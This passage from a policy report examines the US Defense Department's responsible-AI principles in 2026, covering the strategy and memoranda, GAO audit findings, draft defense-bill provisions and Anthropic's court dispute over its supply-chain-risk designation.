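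Declining a job also doesn't give a company command of the army, since DoD can buy from someone else. This answer is weaker when only a few companies make the best models. The issue led to a lawsuit after Anthropic tried to rule out the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and a federal appeals court backed DoD's removal of the company from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

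A vendor can easily delete a usage policy from a contract, but the model may still refuse requests because of how the vendor trained it. Changing that takes more training or a different version of the model. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a rule that AI systems must produce outputs for "all lawful purposes" but later removed it, which EPIC (2026) counted as an improvement. EPIC and three other groups still objected that the draft's "unbiased AI" requirements were ill-defined.

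Hegseth's claim about speed is the weakest part of the strategy. The memo doesn't estimate the risks of moving too slowly or too quickly, and the balance between them must vary by system. A chatbot that drafts a bad memo wastes staff time, while a weapon that mistakes an American patrol for the enemy kills people. Some checks surely cause more delay than their benefits justify, but a useful reform would identify which checks to drop for which systems. The Defense Innovation Board proposed something close to this in 2019, when it asked for a way to classify systems by risk so that low-risk tools could move quickly.

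Deploying AI hastily can also cause delays. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter (Gallego, 2026) that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident with an autonomous weapon, which would give adversaries a reason to provoke one by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". Congress had already taken a more careful approach in the 2026 defense act, at least for the security of contractors' AI. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, DoD must weigh the drawbacks of slower deployment against the benefit of lower security risks, whereas Hegseth's memo "seemingly prized speed above all else".

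### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, which covers DoD and the intelligence agencies and replaces a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", though he still required "rigorous" testing. He also ordered DoD to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

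EPIC saw the result as a removal of guardrails, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it as more cautious than the administration's earlier directives, citing the testing requirement and the ban on unlawful surveillance. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum names the five principles, but comparing these documents with the principles shows how much of their content survives.

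| 2020 principle | January 2026 strategy | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Single accountable leaders" for the main AI projects | Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for lawful use and civil liberties |
| Equitable | No ideological "tuning" | No "ideological bias" |
| Traceable | No counterpart | No direct counterpart |
| Reliable | "Objectively truthful responses" | AI must be "reliable" and "robust", with testing |
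| Governable | No counterpart | AI must be "steerable" and "controllable" |

Klare's reading fits the last two rows. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the governability principle. It also restores robustness, the Board's term that DoD replaced with "effectiveness" in 2020, and defines it to include performance outside the intended conditions. The equity row shows a real change of subject. A ban on ideological bias would not stop the hypothetical detector from mistaking water tankers for military vehicles, because nobody introduced that error for political reasons.

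### What has followed

DoD has issued guidance on the ideological part of the new definition. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). They apply Trump's 2025 order that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, must be truthful and ideologically neutral. One template helps an office choose what a vendor must disclose, another tells vendors which documents to submit, and the third provides contract language. The White House's rules are mandatory, but components can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase.

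The guidance covers a model's answers but not how DoD may use the model, and Harper mentions no "any lawful use" clause. According to the LexBlog post, DoD had not published that language by early 2026. The deadline passed on 8 July, and it remains unclear whether a standard clause is in force. DoD announced agreements in May with eight AI companies for its classified networks, but the White House's fact sheet does not describe their usage terms. It is also unclear whether the CDAO finished the objectivity benchmarks due in April.

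The 2020 principles probably still stand, though with less backing. Hegseth and Trump each ordered DoD to revise its AI guidance, but neither order expressly rescinds or amends the principles. In July 2026 the CDAO's website still pointed readers to the Pathway. A Department of the Air Force page also lists the 2021 memo and the Pathway, and that department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both Hegseth's strategy and an earlier DoD strategy on AI adoption as its authority. This is weak evidence, since web pages often stay online after the policies they describe have ended. DoD may also have changed the principles in an unreleased document.

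The weapons directive matters more in practice, because it makes senior officials check particular weapons against the principles. Trump gave DoD 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. It is not publicly known whether DoD did so, or whether a new version keeps the principles. Congress should know, because a 2023 law requires DoD to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2026 act also requires DoD to send them an unclassified notice of each waiver, with its reasons, within 30 days.

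Congress has not written the five principles into law. The closest it has come is a section of the 2026 act that requires DoD to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems by January 2028. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the section defines few of its terms, so DoD could perhaps substitute other principles for the five. The section counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in DoD use it each year, which could exclude a powerful targeting tool with few users.

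The drafts of the 2027 defense bill would codify parts of the weapons policy. The House version gives DoD a year to update that policy and requires procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end an autonomous system's use of force. The Senate committee's version would write the directive's review process into law and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also set up a record of failures and near misses. But it would rely on DoD's operational testing office, whose budget would fall by two-thirds under DoD's own request, according to the Arms Control Association.

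These provisions would meet some of the critics' demands more directly than the five principles do, if they survive negotiation. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include "robust guardrails" in the bill.

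## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

Supporters and critics of RAI disagree about facts as well as values. Auditors have checked how much of its own plan DoD carried out, but their reported findings include little evidence on whether the work speeds or slows adoption. A dispute over who may set limits on military AI reached the courts in 2026, but the judges in the main case decided a narrower issue.

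### Did the programme change practice?

Most of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A Senate report on the 2025 defense bill included a request for a review of Responsible AI. GAO worked on the review for two years and published it as *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026.

GAO surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). They were the five military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition. By February 2026 CDAO officials knew of 378 uses across DoD and thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. GAO warned that the results do not generalise to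 the rest.

| Finding | Components, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Took at least one step on the governance tenet | 10 |
| Set up oversight bodies in guidance, or began to | 9 |
| Took steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether there would be continuous monitoring | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
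| Saw no requirement for the system that matched the RAI tenets | 4 |

Governance shows the most progress, but a body that exists in a guidance document may rarely meet or never turn down a project. The four respondents who saw no matching requirement are more worrying, because contractors follow the requirements closely. Some of these responses may have an innocent explanation. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were in early stages. She also said the tenets come from a memo, which is "not a department instruction", so officials may have treated them as advice.

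Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously. In the hypothetical example, the Army unit found out about the snow only because it was monitoring the detector. If an official who works on a real system doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it, probably nobody has been assigned to do so yet.

Some components described obstacles that their own staff could not easily remove. The Marine Corps reported that RAI tools were not available in the classified environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force complained that its suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. This lack of disclosure undermines the traceability principle, because an investigator can't check which images trained a detector if the company keeps them secret.

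The survey closed almost five months before Hegseth redefined RAI, so the redefinition cannot explain these gaps. A single survey also cannot show how much of the progress was due to RAI, since components may have set up oversight bodies for other reasons.

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported from the audit that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after its release. The count gives every task the same weight, so naming an RAI lead in each component, which CDAO officials listed among the first tasks they completed, counts as much as a testing framework for all of DoD.

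The RAI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn about other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thought it could lapse again. The change of administration did not start the gap, which began while Hicks was still in office.

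By February 2026, the RAI Division, the CDAO team that runs the programme, had filled three of the ten posts authorised by a 2023 memo. The ten included a post for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The components do much of the assessment work, so the division's three staff don't have to assess all 378 systems. But officials told GAO that more access to expertise would help them use AI responsibly, and the division is an obvious source of it. The shortage probably reflects priorities more than a lack of money, since Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026.

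The restructuring followed DoD's decision in August 2025 to put the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. Its head had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, the level at which the Defense Innovation Board had wanted its steering committee to report. A lower-ranking CDAO has less power to make other offices cooperate. Since January 2026 the same under secretary has also overseen the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive many of the RAI checks that the CDAO promotes. Putting one official in charge of both could lead to sensible trade-offs, but if the CDAO and the board disagree, the CDAO no longer has a direct route to the Deputy Secretary.

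In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, noted that the new term changes neither existing regulations nor the technology. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, announced that its programs would continue "uninterrupted", but the leadership page of its redesigned website lists only Stanley and a deputy, and DoD's spokespeople did not provide an updated account of the office's structure. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty. The page lists nobody as responsible for RAI, and the latest public figure for RAI staff appears to be GAO's count of three.

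Earlier audits found similar delays. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) covers roughly the CDAO's first two years. The office's charter was due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft in June 2024, as was a broader instruction on AI. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four offices that had merged into the CDAO, and the two drafts addressed only six of those documents. The CDAO and DoD's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

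The charter came out in November 2024. DoD then had to revise it after the reorganisation in August 2025, and now expects to finish the new version by April 2027, along with a directive defining its components' roles. That would be five years after GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that DoD define those roles. DoD has carried out the other six recommendations in that audit. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that DoD could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce, which makes training hard to plan. Two of the three recommendations in that audit remain open, and DoD has partly addressed the third.

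In the 2026 audit, GAO recommended that DoD give the Working Council a charter and address the RAI Division's staffing needs. DoD agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and the workforce.

The evidence is weakest on individual systems. Neither NPR nor EconoTimes mentions a system that a team changed, delayed or abandoned because of an RAI check. One well-documented case would show more about practice than the number of finished tasks, and it would answer critics who think the RAI label restrains nothing.

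### Does assessment speed adoption or slow it?

The findings reported from these audits do not test Hicks's claim that assessment speeds up adoption or Hegseth's claim that such checks hold it back. They cover documents, meetings and staff, and do not compare similar projects with and without RAI work. A fair test would make that comparison and record how long each project took, what it cost, how often the system failed and whether units used it.

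People on both sides have mostly restated their arguments. GAO wrote that DoD must develop AI responsibly so that troops can "quickly and confidently adopt it", which is DoD's own argument from 2022. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that RAI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows operators a system's strengths and limits. This is sensible, but it mainly supports testing, and a project could test well without adopting the rest of RAI. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", but in the passage NPR quoted, he did not estimate how much of that time was due to RAI.

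The audits give some reason to doubt that RAI was a large barrier. The toolkit was voluntary, the council went more than half a year without meeting, and most posts on the central team were vacant. A programme this weak is unlikely to have delayed many projects, or to have sped many up. At least some delays had other causes. Officials told the DoD Inspector General that the CDAO's charter was late because so many offices had to coordinate on it and too few people worked on publishing policy. The senior reviews of autonomous weapons could cause delays, since they are usually mandatory, but the findings don't cover how long those reviews take.

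Vincent reported that use and funding of the Maven Smart System, DoD's main AI platform for command and intelligence, surged in 2026, largely because DoD's leaders ordered that it become a permanent program. Orders and money can evidently drive adoption without an ethics assessment. But a unit may install software on orders and still check all its output by hand, so the number of users would not show whether trust matters.

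Simply comparing teams that use the toolkit with teams that don't would also be misleading, because teams with riskier systems have more reason to use it. Suppose that simple tools normally take 10 weeks to field and weapons software takes 50, and that the toolkit saves 5 weeks on either. If eight out of ten toolkit projects are weapons software, but only two out of ten other projects are, the toolkit projects take 37 weeks on average and the others take 18. The toolkit would seem to double the time, even though it shortened every project that used it.

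DoD could avoid this problem by requiring the toolkit in some offices a year before others and comparing similar projects. It should already be collecting some of the data, since Hegseth's strategy calls for metrics on how new AI capabilities affect missions. However, in a separate audit, officials told GAO that DoD's policies did not require them to collect lessons from buying AI, such as lessons about contract terms or testing requirements. If the RAI leads wrote the reports the Pathway called for on barriers and failures, those reports may be DoD's best evidence of its rules' effects.

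### Who may set limits beyond the law?

DoD and Anthropic were close partners before their dispute. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first leading AI model on highly restricted classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

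On 24 February 2026, about six weeks after ordering that contracts include "any lawful use" language, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had taken part in the Board's consultations in 2019. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February, and the company refused on the 26th. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, DoD's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

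In practice, the designation bars defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which goes further than ending a contract. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that DoD more typically applies the label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. DoD could instead have let the contract end and bought from another company, much as it carried on without Google after Project Maven.

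DoD argued that elected officials should control the military and that a vendor might withhold its model. Anthropic wanted to ban the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that attack without human intervention. The surveillance ban restricts DoD only if the law permits some such surveillance, and in that case no voter approved the restriction. Otherwise, the dispute is only about who decides. The ban on autonomous weapons did restrict DoD, because DoD's directive allows them after senior review. The five principles don't forbid either use, so a company that wanted such a ban had to put it in a contract.

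Anthropic challenged DoD in two courts because there were two parallel designations. In the summer of 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company, finding that DoD had retaliated against it. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for DoD in the other case, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority held that DoD had "ample support" for its view that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a national-security risk under a 2018 law on supply chains. The appeals court's ruling is about when DoD may exclude a supplier, and does not settle whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

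On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that DoD skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A week later 17 former officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They called the security risk a pretext, since DoD had announced the penalty on social media before it produced a formal justification. They also complained that DoD had never explained why it should have the capability for mass domestic surveillance. This complaint would stand even if DoD won, because DoD demands permission for every lawful use and so never has to specify which uses it wants.

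In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear Anthropic's case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and the rehearing request was still pending then.

DoD has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, that the migration was nearly complete and that DoD had begun to deploy leading models tuned for military use. DoD could evidently find substitutes, so Anthropic's terms did not leave it without AI. But the change took more than six months, which supports DoD's worry about depending on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war.

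The usage terms in DoD's May agreements with eight AI companies would show whether Anthropic's limits were unusual, but the White House's fact sheet omits them. If some of the eight kept similar limits in another form, such as in how they train their models, DoD objected mainly to how Anthropic set its limits. If all eight accepted any lawful use, their contracts no longer restrict how DoD uses their models, and any limits have to come from Congress, the courts or DoD itself.
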